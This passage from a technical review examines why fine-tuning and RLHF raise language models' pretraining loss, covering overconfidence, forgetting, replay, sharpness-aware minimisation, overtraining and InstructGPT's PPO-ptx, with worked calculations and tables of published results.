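Cubing the probabilities adds about 0.23 nats, slightly more than the whole rise in the dense model's loss. The order of the three tokens stays the same throughout, so a multiple-choice test with these tokens as its options would give the same score in every row. (With answers several tokens long, the rescaling differs from one position to the next, and the order can occasionally change.)

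The last column applies the distance-and-curvature formula to a single parameter, $\beta$. The distance is $\beta - 1$, and the curvature is the variance of $\ln p$, which is 0.133 here. The prediction is almost exact for a small step but too high for a large one, as Watts and colleagues found with real models.

Tuned models become overconfident. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six pairs of base and instruction-tuned models and reports that tuning raised average accuracy by 3.7 percent. Tuning also raised the expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, by 13.1 percent. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (2026) describes pretrained models as fairly well calibrated, both on next tokens and on answers to questions, and lists reinforcement learning fine-tuning among the things that disturb this calibration.

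Part of the damage can be undone without changing how the model ranks tokens. In *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small add-on that chooses a temperature for each token prediction of a model tuned with RLHF. On three benchmarks, it improved calibration by 10 to 50 percent or more over earlier correction methods. As *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) points out, a temperature can only flatten or sharpen the probabilities a model already assigns, so the add-on corrected the model's confidence without reordering the tokens.

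It is less clear whether sharpening explains the higher loss on human-written text. Cao and colleagues gave base models the openings of Wikipedia passages, stories and programming solutions, and compared the models' continuations with the human originals. Lowering the temperature from 1 to between 0.95 and 0.8 made the models' own text less varied and raised their loss on the human text. Instruction tuning had the same two effects. This fits the sharpening account, but it doesn't prove that tuning works like a lower temperature, because the drop in variety was in the models' own text.

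Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, studied both model-written and human-written text. On its own writing, an RLHF model gave its top token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with well under 0.7 for the base model. On human writing, by contrast, the RLHF models spread non-negligible probability (more than one in 100 million) over slightly more tokens than their base models did. That count describes the tail of the distribution and gives little information about its peak, so some sharpening could still be present. But it suggests that RLHF does not act like a uniformly lower temperature on web pages.

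Li and colleagues also tested the rankings directly, using the last words of LAMBADA passages. They counted how many wrong tokens each model ranked above the right one, which depends only on the order of the probabilities, not their sizes.

| Llama 2 model | Correct last word (%) | Average number of wrong tokens ranked higher |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.41 | 7.62 |
| 7B, RLHF | 56.70 | 9.99 |
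| 70B, base | 67.60 | 6.18 |
| 70B, RLHF | 66.47 | 8.64 |

The rankings got worse in both models, so RLHF did more than sharpen the probabilities, which would have left each pair of rows identical. In the 70B model, the share of correct last words fell by only about one point, while the average number of wrong tokens ranked above the right one rose by 40 percent. Most of the deterioration was therefore probably on words that the base model already had trouble predicting, and a benchmark that scores only the top choice would have missed it. Askell and colleagues found that LAMBADA scores also depend heavily on formatting, so the size of the 7B model's decline is hard to interpret.

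### A lost fact that barely moves the average

Knowledge can also disappear without a noticeable rise in loss. Suppose that one token in 1,000 states a fact and that the base model predicts these tokens with a loss of 0.1 nats, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.90. Tuning then destroys all the facts, and the loss on the tokens goes up to 5 nats, a probability below 0.01. If nothing else changes, the average loss rises by

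$$\frac{5 - 0.1}{1000} = 0.0049 \text{ nats}$$

The model has lost all of the facts, but its perplexity has grown by only half a percent. The dense model's loss rose about forty times as much. So a small rise in pretraining loss doesn't show that a model has kept its knowledge.

The result depends on how common such tokens are, and one in 1,000 is an invented figure. If one token in 24 depended on a fact that tuning had destroyed, the average loss would rise by about 0.2 nats, the same as for the dense model. So a rise of that size could come entirely from lost facts or entirely from misplaced confidence, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

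Meng and colleagues found a case in which a few tokens determined a benchmark score, though the benchmark tested reasoning rather than facts. They compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics. Under one training recipe, the model's predictions were almost unchanged at more than 98 percent of positions in its own answers, but its accuracy on the 2024 problems of the AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 8 to about 25 percent. They then had the base model write the solutions and substituted the trained model's choice only where the two models' predictions diverged strongly. About 38 substitutions per solution, or about 4 percent of the tokens, raised the base model's accuracy to the trained model's level. Conversely, putting about 29 of the base model's choices into the trained model's solutions lowered its accuracy to 8 percent.

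### Whether the model merely expects a chat

One possible explanation for the rise is that tuning leaves the model's knowledge of web text intact and only makes the model treat each new document as a likely chat. This would limit how far the loss can rise. Researchers have tested a broader version of the idea, called implicit task inference. The calculation below is a simple bound for an idealised model, not a published result.

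Imagine a model that contains two complete predictors, $W$ for web pages and $C$ for chats, and gives web pages a prior weight $w$:

$$M(x) = w\,W(x) + (1-w)\,C(x)$$

Tuning changes only $w$. Since $M(x)$ is at least $w\,W(x)$, the loss on a whole document satisfies

$$-\ln M(x) \le -\ln W(x) - \ln w$$

If the base model relied on $W$ alone and tuning cut the web weight to 0.01, the extra loss is at most $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$ nats for the entire document. Averaged over 1,024 tokens, that is at most 0.0045 nats per token, about a fortieth of the dense model's rise.

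The increase in loss is so small because each token that is more probable under $W$ than under $C$ shifts the mixture's weight back towards $W$. If web tokens are on average one nat more probable under $W$, odds of 99 to 1 against a web page become even after about five tokens. From then on, the model predicts nearly as well as before.

The web weight would have to be around $10^{-89}$ to add an average of 0.2 nats per token over 1,024 tokens. Short documents loosen the bound because the penalty applies again at the start of each one, but five documents in 1,024 tokens would still add at most 0.022 nats per token. A changed expectation at the start of a document therefore cannot account for rises of 0.2 to 0.4 nats, so the predictions themselves must have changed well into the documents.

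Unlike this ideal, real networks have no separate predictors for web pages and chats, so training on chats can alter the web predictions directly. They may also be bad at using the preceding text to correct their predictions. If a tuned model never learned from that text and gave chat-style predictions a weight of 0.2 at every token, its extra loss could be as high as $-\ln 0.8 = 0.22$ nats per token, even with its web predictor intact. The calculation for the ideal case rules out a model that expects a chat and then recovers, but not one that keeps giving weight to chat-style predictions throughout a web page. Plotting the extra loss against position in the document would show whether the model recovers.

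Some evidence suggests that a shift towards expecting chat does not fully explain the rise in loss. A model that had shifted towards chat should predict chats better. Li and colleagues measured perplexity on nine collections of text, three of them conversations with assistants, and the RLHF models did worse than their base models even on those three. RLHF rewards a model for writing answers that score well, not for matching the full range of answers in a dataset. Ordinary instruction tuning does train the model to lower the loss on its training examples, so the finding may not apply to it.

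Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, used 120 pairs of base and post-trained models to predict more than 10,000 decisions that people had made in games such as bargaining over money. They correlated the probabilities each model gave to words such as "accept" and "reject" with what the players did. The base model predicted better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. To test whether the prompt's format was responsible, they also gave both models the same format. The base model still won by 5 to 1 with plain text and by 5.3 to 1 with the chat format.

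The differences also depended on whether a game had one round or many. In single-round games, the post-trained models won the comparison by about 4 to 1, and their predictions were closer to the textbook solution. Post-training had apparently shifted their predictions towards textbook play, which makes them more accurate when people do play that way and less accurate when people retaliate or return favours over many rounds. A general expectation of chat would not easily produce this pattern.

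### Comparing predictions token by token

The most cited comparison of individual predictions makes tuning look superficial. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) had tuned models answer 1,000 requests, always choosing the most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same request and the answer so far, and checked how it ranked the tuned model's token. With Llama 2 7B and its chat version, the base model ranked that token first at 77.7 percent of positions and among its top three at 92.2 percent. In three pairs of models, they classified only 5 to 7 percent of positions as clearly shifted.

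Most of the shifted tokens were matters of style or caution, such as "Thank", "However", "Here" and "cannot". Tokens that carried the facts mostly did not shift. In one example, the base model could produce the answer, "Chihuahua", once it was given the opening words "Thank you for asking! The". The base and tuned models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on. Lin and colleagues conclude that the knowledge in a tuned model's answers comes mostly from pretraining.

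This is good evidence that many facts survive tuning, but weak evidence about the pretraining loss. The comparison used answers written by the tuned model, whereas the pretraining loss is measured on web pages. It also recorded only the rank of one token at each position. In the three-token example above, cubing the probabilities would add 0.23 nats to the loss, but Lin and colleagues would still class the position as unshifted.

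*Nudging* (2024) repeated the analysis with larger models, including Llama 2 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and found that, in chat answers, base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. If this extrapolates to web pages, tuning would mostly affect the positions that already contribute most to the loss, such as the word after an opening "The", and would tend to spare confident predictions, such as "Paris" after "The capital of France is". The pretraining loss could then rise considerably while scores on questions the model answers confidently hardly changed.

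*The Imitation Game* (2026) applied the method of Lin and colleagues to reasoning and mathematics problems, and found that GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, changed the base model's predictions much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Much of the change caused by supervised fine-tuning was in what the model said and how it presented it, not only in how it reasoned.

Meng and colleagues compared whole probability distributions instead of ranks and got a similar result. After reinforcement learning, between 83 and 98 percent of positions showed almost no divergence from the base model, depending on the recipe. Supervised fine-tuning on 42,000 examples changed many more positions, spread over the entire answer, and more often promoted tokens from outside the base model's top three. The largest changes were usually at positions where the base model had been uncertain, and the tuned model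 was much less uncertain there. Supervised fine-tuning therefore sharpened some of the base model's preferences and changed others. The fine-tuning examples were long solutions from a reasoning model, so shorter chat-style data might produce a different pattern.

To avoid the uncertainty about natural text, Luo and colleagues invented a language. In its grammar, each symbol expands into a pair of other symbols over several levels, with a choice of rules at each step. Because they wrote the grammar, they could compute the lowest possible loss exactly. They pretrained small transformers on the full grammar, then tuned them on sequences that used only half the rules.

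The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, and their loss on sequences built from those rules rose quickly. In another test, the deleted rules appeared only in the preceding text, and the next token followed a rule that tuning had kept. Loss on this test stayed close to the lowest possible value for a long time, which means the models could still interpret the rules they no longer used. This ability declined only after orders of magnitude more tuning.

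The models stopped using the deleted rules after a time proportional to $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and stopped understanding them after a time proportional to $1/\eta^2$. Halving the learning rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. Luo and colleagues saw a similar delay in a model that they pretrained on two languages and then tuned on one. In both experiments the tuning data covered only part of what the model had already seen, whereas instruction tuning also introduces new formats and sometimes new facts.

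## Experiments that measure how far the pretraining loss rises

Several research groups have pretrained their own models, fine-tuned them and measured how much the pretraining loss rose. Because they control both stages, they can vary one factor at a time, such as model size or the length of pretraining. Their experiments show what makes the rise larger or smaller, and that developers can often avoid most of it. The researchers usually treat the rise as a measure of lost knowledge, but the evidence for that is weaker.

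### A formula for the rise

Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text, including computer code from GitHub, company e-mails, mathematics problems and Wikipedia articles. They used between 300,000 and 30 million tokens of each kind and trained on the same text repeatedly. In some runs they also used replay, which means mixing pretraining text into the later training, at a share of 0.1 to 5 percent. They measured the models when the loss on held-out fine-tuning text was lowest, before overfitting began.

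For each kind of text, they fitted one formula to the pretraining loss after 125 such runs:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1+Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$\mathcal{L}_0$ is the base model's pretraining loss, $D$ is the number of unique tokens in the fine-tuning set, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $p$ is the replay fraction. The other letters are constants that depend on the kind of text.

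The rise grows with $D$ because a model takes longer to overfit a larger set, so it trains for longer and drifts further. Larger models drift less. Replay has the same effect on the rise as multiplying $N$ by $1+Bp$, so a small model with replay forgets as little as a larger one without it.

The last term, $E$, is 0.05 or 0.06 nats for every kind of text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate. Pretraining ended at a very low rate, which lets a model settle close to a minimum, and fine-tuning restarted at a rate about three times as high. On their account, training on more web pages at the higher rate would also have raised the loss, so the new material does not cause this part of the rise.

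Take a model with 109 million parameters and 30 million tokens of GitHub code. The published constants are $A = 85$, $B = 1512$, $\alpha = 0.61$, $\beta = 0.33$ and $E = 0.05$. Without replay, the rise is

$$\frac{85 \times (3\times 10^{7})^{0.33}}{(1.09\times 10^{8})^{0.61}} + 0.05 \approx 0.31 + 0.05 = 0.36 \text{ nats}$$

With 1 percent replay, $1 + Bp$ is about 16, so the model forgets as if it were 16 times larger. The first term shrinks from 0.31 to 0.06 and the total rise in loss falls to 0.11 nats, so perplexity goes up by 11 percent instead of 44 percent.

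The same calculation for other cases, all with 30 million tokens, gives these figures:

| Fine-tuning text | Parameters | Rise without replay (nats) | Rise with 1% replay (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 41 million | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| GitHub code | 109 million | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GitHub code | 1.27 billion | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Mathematics problems | 109 million | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Wikipedia | 109 million | 0.12 | 0.09 |

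Training on the mathematics problems, which are very unlike web pages, raises the pretraining loss most, but replay also helps most there. Wikipedia resembles the pretraining text, so training on it causes little rise for replay to prevent.

These values are approximate. The published exponents have only two decimals, and rounding alone could change the 0.31 by almost a fifth. Bethune and colleagues report that the formula's average error is 0.49 percent of the whole loss, which is about 0.015 nats for a model with a loss of 3 nats. That is about 4 percent of a rise of 0.36 nats, but about a quarter of a rise of 0.06.

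The formula is also not direct evidence about instruction tuning, because the 12 collections are text corpora, not instruction sets. Two of them, mathematics problems and Stack Exchange posts, pair questions with answers, but the models trained on them as ordinary text, not as requests to an assistant. Extrapolating the formula to the dense model of Tibrewal and colleagues would also be unsafe, because its training conversations may have contained more than ten times as many tokens as the largest collection. The general pattern probably still holds, with the loss rising more when the model is small or the new text is unfamiliar.

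### Drift and lack of room

In one run with a 1 percent replay share, fine-tuning reached its best point after about 1,800 steps, when the model had seen only about 600,000 tokens of replayed web pages, compared with billions in pretraining. That is far too little to reteach the model what it had learned, so replay must work mainly by preserving its existing predictions.

Experiments with text that the model itself generates support this. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) pretrained a 205-million-parameter model on FineWeb-Edu, the same collection that Tibrewal and colleagues used, and fine-tuned it on mathematical web text. During fine-tuning, they penalised the model's KL divergence from the base model on passages sampled from the base model. This nearly eliminated the rise in pretraining loss, and using real pretraining text instead worked no better.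 The sampled passages contain no information that the base model lacked. Most of the rise in this experiment therefore came from unnecessary changes to the model's predictions on web pages.

A model can also run out of capacity to store new information. Marek and colleagues cite estimates that a transformer can store 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter. If pretraining has used up that capacity, learning something new means overwriting something old, and no penalty can prevent it. They tested this with models of 6 million parameters pretrained mostly on English or on a mixture of English and Spanish, and then fine-tuned on Spanish. With the penalty, a model pretrained on 20 tokens per parameter improved at Spanish without getting worse at English. A model pretrained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve at Spanish only by getting worse at English, and under a strong penalty such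 heavily trained models never reached the target loss on Spanish.

The penalty helps to distinguish drift from lack of room. If it removes the rise without hurting performance on the new task, the rise came from drift, and if it blocks learning, the model had no room. Tibrewal and colleagues pretrained their dense model on about 47 tokens per parameter and their memory model on about 26, which is far closer to the drift case than to the case where the model has no room. Lack of room is therefore an unlikely reason for the rises they measured, and a little replay might have removed much of them.

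Other studies confirm that replay helps. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a 99-million-parameter model on English, then French, then German. Its final loss on English was 4.70 nats without replay and 4.03 with a replay share of 25 percent. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can even improve performance on the new task, and that this benefit is about the same at every model size they tried. In the formula of Bethune and colleagues, small models benefit most, but the benefit is in pretraining loss rather than performance on the new task.

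### Longer pretraining, more damage

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* that a better base model can hold up worse under fine-tuning. They pretrained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, then disturbed them in two ways.

In the simpler test, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the parameters. Noise of the same strength raised perplexity more in models with longer pretraining. At first, extra pretraining improved the base model by more than it increased the harm from noise, so the loss after adding noise fell. Beyond some point, that loss rose with further pretraining, producing a U-shaped curve. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate on mathematics, code or question answering produced the same pattern, which they call catastrophic overtraining.

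They explain the pattern with a simplified model, a network of two linear layers that learns the features of its task one at a time, strongest first. Learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$. But it also gives noise another direction in which to do harm, and noise of variance $\gamma^2$ in a network of width $d$ then adds $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. The net change is

$$2d\gamma^2\sigma - \sigma^2 = (2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

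This is positive once $\sigma$ is smaller than $2d\gamma^2$. From then on, each new feature improves the base model but makes the disturbed model worse, because the features learned late are weak and lower the loss by less than their added sensitivity to noise raises it. Stronger noise makes the turning point come earlier, as it did in the experiments.

A lower learning rate in fine-tuning can delay the upturn in pretraining loss, but the model usually learns less of the new task. When Springer and colleagues chose the learning rate that worked best for each new task, the pretraining loss still turned upward on four of the six tasks shown.

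They also looked for the effect in OLMo-1B, a released model with 1 billion parameters and published checkpoints from different stages of pretraining. They tuned the checkpoints on instruction data and compared benchmark scores. After tuning, the checkpoint pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored over 2 percent lower on several benchmarks than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion, although it was the better model before tuning. These checkpoints come from a single run and differ in learning rate as well as in the amount of data, a complication that the experiments with small models avoid.

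The effect did not appear in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That may be because 3 trillion tokens is only about 430 per parameter for this model, and the smaller model was still improving at 2,300. Many released models are trained on well over 430 tokens per parameter. Llama 3 8B, for example, was trained on about 1,900.

### Flatter minima

In the formula for the expected rise, curvature multiplies the squared distance. If fragility comes from high curvature, a pretraining method that finds flatter minima should reduce the damage. Watts and colleagues tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the parameters to a nearby point where the loss is higher, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This favours regions where the loss is low throughout, but it roughly doubles the computation per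 step.

A model fine-tuned at a tiny learning rate forgets little, but it also learns little, so Watts and colleagues fine-tuned each base model at many learning rates and compared the pretraining loss at equal fine-tuning loss. In their main example, fine-tuning a 60-million-parameter model on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 nats when the model had been pretrained normally and by about 0.1 nats when it had been pretrained with SAM.

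This example is extreme. The model had seen 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, and SAM's advantage was smaller after shorter pretraining. SAM still had an advantage when the base models had equal pretraining loss, so it was not simply slowing pretraining down. Two changes that take less compute than SAM also reduced the later damage, even where they made the base model slightly worse. These were raising the peak learning rate and lowering the learning rate over a shorter final phase.

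SAM helped these small models least with the instruction-tuning dataset Tülu 3, which is closer to the pretraining text than code is. The 80 percent reduction on code is therefore a poor guide to how much SAM helps with instruction tuning.

In their larger experiment, they trained OLMo-2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on 4 trillion tokens, on another 50 billion tokens with either SAM or the usual method. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM version had lost 31 percent less than the other version. Of the four datasets, Tülu 3 had the largest reduction, at 35 percent. Music data had none, although it had been among the cases with the largest gains in the small models.

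The results for the 1-billion-parameter model use "forgetting" to mean the drop in its average score on ten benchmarks, whereas the other results use the rise in pretraining loss. The reversal may come from the model's size, the way SAM was applied or the change of measure, and the experiment cannot separate these. If the change of measure is responsible, closeness to the pretraining text limits the rise in loss more than the fall in benchmark scores.

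A model with a lower pretraining loss before fine-tuning can still end up with a worse trade-off between learning and forgetting. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) compared AdamW, the standard optimiser, with a newer one called Muon in about 600 pretraining and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon always gave the lower pretraining loss before fine-tuning, but AdamW gave the better trade-off after fine-tuning once pretraining was long enough. For a mathematics dataset, AdamW overtook Muon at 320 pretraining tokens per parameter in a model with 30 million parameters and at only 10 in one with 600 million.

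To explain the reversal, they measured how far a model's raw score for the right token lies above its average score for the wrong ones, divided by the spread of the wrong scores. The larger this ratio, the more the scores can be disturbed before a wrong token outranks the right one. Muon had the larger ratio after short pretraining and AdamW after long pretraining, which matches the fine-tuning results. Two models with nearly the same loss can therefore differ in how easily their token rankings change, and multiple-choice scores depend on those rankings.

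### Early exposure to later data

The choice of pretraining data also matters. In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) mixed some of the data for a later stage into pretraining. They trained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters in three stages: pretraining on web text, post-training on either music data or the instruction dataset FLAN, and further fine-tuning on something else, such as chemistry. They wanted to see how much the models would retain from the second stage after the third.

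In one experiment, every model was post-trained on music data until it stopped improving. At that point, the models that had also trained on music data during pretraining had almost the same loss on it as those that had not. After fine-tuning on chemistry, however, the models with music data in pretraining had a lower loss on music than the others.

The models with early exposure had also seen more music data in total. To rule this out, Feng and colleagues kept the total fixed and varied how it was split between pretraining and post-training. Saving all of it for post-training gave the lowest loss on music immediately after that stage. Moving some of it into pretraining raised that loss but lowered the loss on music after the chemistry stage.

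Early exposure also limited the rise in pretraining loss. Feng and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used. If pretraining includes some of the post-training data, the network develops separate features for it, and post-training can build on those. Otherwise post-training has to alter features that the network also uses for general text, which raises the pretraining loss. This explanation is a theorem for the linear network but a hypothesis for real transformers. It fits the measured losses, but the experiments did not look for such features inside the models.

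Like the division of labour that Tibrewal and colleagues proposed, this account attributes retention to storage that later training does not change. Unlike theirs, it predicts that the pretraining loss should rise less when the new material has its own features. In the model with the memory bank, the loss rose more.

Replay during post-training added to the benefit of early exposure, though at 1 billion parameters it helped more on general text than on the post-training data. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, Baek, Monti and colleagues (2026) also found that replay did not replace early exposure, which kept its advantage at every replay setting they tried.

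### Whether equal loss means equal ability

Feng and colleagues give two reasons for measuring loss instead of task accuracy. First, models this small score close to chance, so their accuracy is mostly noise, whereas loss is smooth and can show small differences. The ARC-Challenge scores of Tibrewal and colleagues, which differ by a handful of questions, illustrate this problem. Second, citing earlier work, Feng and colleagues say that models with the same pretraining loss perform equally well on tasks.

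The main evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They pretrained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on different amounts of the same English and Chinese text, and tested them on 12 tasks. On each task, models of all sizes fell on the same curve of score against pretraining loss, so a small model with long pretraining did as well as a large one with short pretraining if their losses were equal. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions with no passage to read, the rank correlation between loss and score was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every reduction in loss came with a higher score.

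On MMLU the correlation was weaker, −0.804, because all models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats. Only below that did scores improve. A rise in loss that takes place entirely above such a threshold cannot lower the score, whatever it does to the model. (The threshold of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokeniser.)

Du and colleagues state clearly that the relation holds for models that share a corpus, tokeniser and architecture and have not been fine-tuned. There are exceptions outside these conditions. In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) pretrained models on artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss. Among models that had practically reached it, larger ones scored better after fine-tuning on classification tasks, and scores kept improving when pretraining continued after the loss had stopped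 falling. Flatter minima were associated with better results. Du and colleagues reply that real language models are far from the lowest possible loss, and that their own study used models without fine-tuning.

There is also an exception in a more realistic setting. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares versions of OLMo-2-1B that differ only in weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during pretraining. The version with the lowest pretraining loss, 2.609 nats, did noticeably worse after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706. These scores measure how well the models learned from fine-tuning, so they don't contradict the curve for base models, but they show that the curve can fail to predict performance after fine-tuning.

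Feng and colleagues need a further step to use this relation, because Du and colleagues compared models during pretraining, when grammar, facts and reading improved together as the loss fell. Fine-tuning raises the loss again, but it doesn't return the model to an earlier stage of pretraining. Suppose one model reaches a loss of 2.8 nats in pretraining and rises to 3.0 when tuned on conversations, while an identical model stops pretraining at 3.0. The second model never learned some of what the first did. The first may have lost the same things, or it may have become overconfident, which can add 0.2 nats without changing how it ranks the possible next tokens. The curve for base models can't distinguish between these explanations.

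Marek and colleagues convert the loss after fine-tuning into an equivalent amount of pretraining. A value of 90 percent means that the loss is what the model would have had with 10 percent fewer pretraining tokens. This scale makes the loss easy to interpret, but it does not imply that the tuned model knows only what the less trained one knows. Du and colleagues note that instruction tuning can improve scores on MMLU and GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems. If a tuned model's scores improve while its pretraining loss rises, it no longer fits the curve that relates pretraining loss to scores.

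One could test whether pretraining loss still tracks ability after tuning by giving the same benchmarks to a tuned model and to an earlier base checkpoint with the same pretraining loss. The models would have to be large enough to score well above chance, and evaluators would have to account for the tuned model's greater skill at answering in the expected format. If the two scored alike across many tasks, loss would also be a fair substitute for ability after tuning. Without such a comparison, the experiments with small models show how large the rise in loss is and what causes it, but not which abilities it reflects.

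Another test by Watts and colleagues shows that damage can be very uneven. Without training on any new text, they rounded the parameters of OLMo-2-1B to 4 bits each, a common way to make a model cheaper to run. In the version without SAM, the score on GSM8K, which tests arithmetic, fell from 44.0 to 21.6 percent. Scores on two tests of factual knowledge fell much less, from 44.3 to 42.2 percent on MMLU and from 55.1 to 50.2 percent on TriviaQA. An average loss over web text could not reveal this difference.

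## Experiments on whether staying close to the old model protects its abilities

If a rise in pretraining loss reflects lost ability, methods that keep a model close to its old predictions should also protect its benchmark scores. In experiments with several such methods, they usually did. But the size of the rise poorly predicts how much ability is lost. In one experiment, pretraining loss had risen by almost the same amount in two versions of the same model, but one version's benchmark scores had fallen by 6.7 points and the other's by only 0.5. How well a method protects the scores also depends on which text it uses to keep the predictions close to the old ones.

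### Replay in InstructGPT

OpenAI ran an early test while building InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, first fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that people had written and then applied RLHF, using a reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO. In the RLHF stage, they trained the model $\pi$ to maximise

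$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\ln \pi(z)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a user's prompt, $y$ is the model's answer and $r$ is the score from the reward model, which predicts people's preferences. The term with $\beta$ is a KL penalty, which keeps the answers close to those of the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}$. The last term, weighted by $\gamma$, rewards the model for predicting passages $z$ of pretraining text, so it is a form of replay. Ouyang and colleagues call the method PPO when $\gamma$ is zero and PPO-ptx otherwise.

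Plain PPO lowered scores on several standard tests. SQuADv2 and DROP consist of questions about a passage, and DROP questions often require counting or arithmetic. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a description. The fourth test is translation from French to English. The table shows results for the 175-billion-parameter models, with and without worked examples in the prompt.

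| Test | Examples in prompt | GPT-3 | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 | yes | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| SQuADv2 | no | 64.30 | 43.68 | 59.85 |
| DROP | yes | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| DROP | no | 27.53 | 13.08 | 15.23 |
| Translation | yes | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| Translation | no | 38.92 | 24.16 | 34.28 |
| HellaSwag | yes | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| HellaSwag | no | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

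With examples in the prompt, replay recovered everything PPO had lost on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of the loss on DROP and translation. The HellaSwag score ended above GPT-3's. People rated the answers about as highly as before. But without examples in the prompt, replay recovered only 2 of the 14 points lost on DROP.

Answer format probably caused part of the decline. The two passage tests score an answer by how well its words match a reference answer, so a long answer scores lower even if it is right. A comparison model that had only supervised fine-tuning scored 15.79 on DROP without examples, far below GPT-3. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 35.85, slightly above GPT-3's 35.27. Fine-tuning had changed how this model answered without removing its ability to do the task. Even with examples, the plain PPO model trailed GPT-3 by 7 points, so format may not explain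 all of its decline.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty in place of replay, using the 1.3-billion-parameter model. They raised $\beta$ to 2, a hundred times its usual value, and measured the divergence from the original GPT-3. The reward dropped significantly, and the scores on DROP and SQuADv2 still never fully recovered. A replay weight $\gamma$ of 20 or more restored them.

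The likely reason is that the KL penalty applies only to the model's answers to users' prompts, whereas replay trains the model on pretraining text. Marek and colleagues showed with a small model that a KL penalty on general text can work.

Ouyang and colleagues replayed eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement learning episode, which doubled the training time. When they replayed only four, the pretraining loss often kept rising throughout training.

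### Loss and benchmark scores on the same models

Thede, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Replay on Demand*, measured both the rise in loss and the fall in scores on the same models. They continued pretraining base models on legal or German text for about 12 billion tokens. One of these models was Nemotron-Nano-12B, for which they had NVIDIA's original pretraining data to replay.

They measured the rise in loss on held-out general text and the average drop in scores across four groups of multiple-choice tests, covering factual knowledge, reasoning, common sense and multilingual ability. Both measures count any improvement as zero, so a gain in one area cannot offset a decline in another.

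Their method selects what to replay during training. At each step it draws twice as many passages as it needs, about half new text and half general text. It scores a new passage by the model's loss on it minus the loss of a specialist model already trained on the new text. It scores a general passage by how much the model's loss on it has risen since training began. The model then trains on the highest-scoring half. There is no replay at first, because the model has not yet forgotten anything, but towards the end replay makes up 19 to 32 percent of each batch.

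The table shows the Nemotron runs on legal text.

| Training | Loss on legal text | Rise in general loss (nats) | Fall in scores (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replay | 0.972 | 0.553 | 12.2 |
| 10% replay | 0.967 | 0.125 | 6.7 |
| 20% replay | 0.970 | 0.082 | 5.5 |
| Replay on Demand (21% on average) | 0.967 | 0.071 | 4.9 |
| 50% replay, double budget | 0.976 | 0.057 | 4.6 |
| 50% replay | 0.992 | 0.024 | 3.6 |

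Replay on Demand cut the rise in loss by 43 percent and the fall in scores by 27 percent compared with a fixed replay share of 10 percent, and the model learned the legal text equally well. Much of this gain comes from replaying more, since a fixed share of 20 percent did almost as well.

In these six runs, scores fell less whenever loss rose less, but not in proportion. Going from no replay to 50 percent replay removed 96 percent of the rise in loss but only 70 percent of the fall in scores. A model can therefore have nearly its original loss and still score several points lower than before.

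Thede and colleagues fully tested five combinations of model and text. Within each combination, the two measures have a correlation of 0.93 to 0.99 across the runs with and without replay, calculated from the published figures. Each correlation is based on four to six runs, and much of it comes from the run without replay, which is far worse than the others on both measures.

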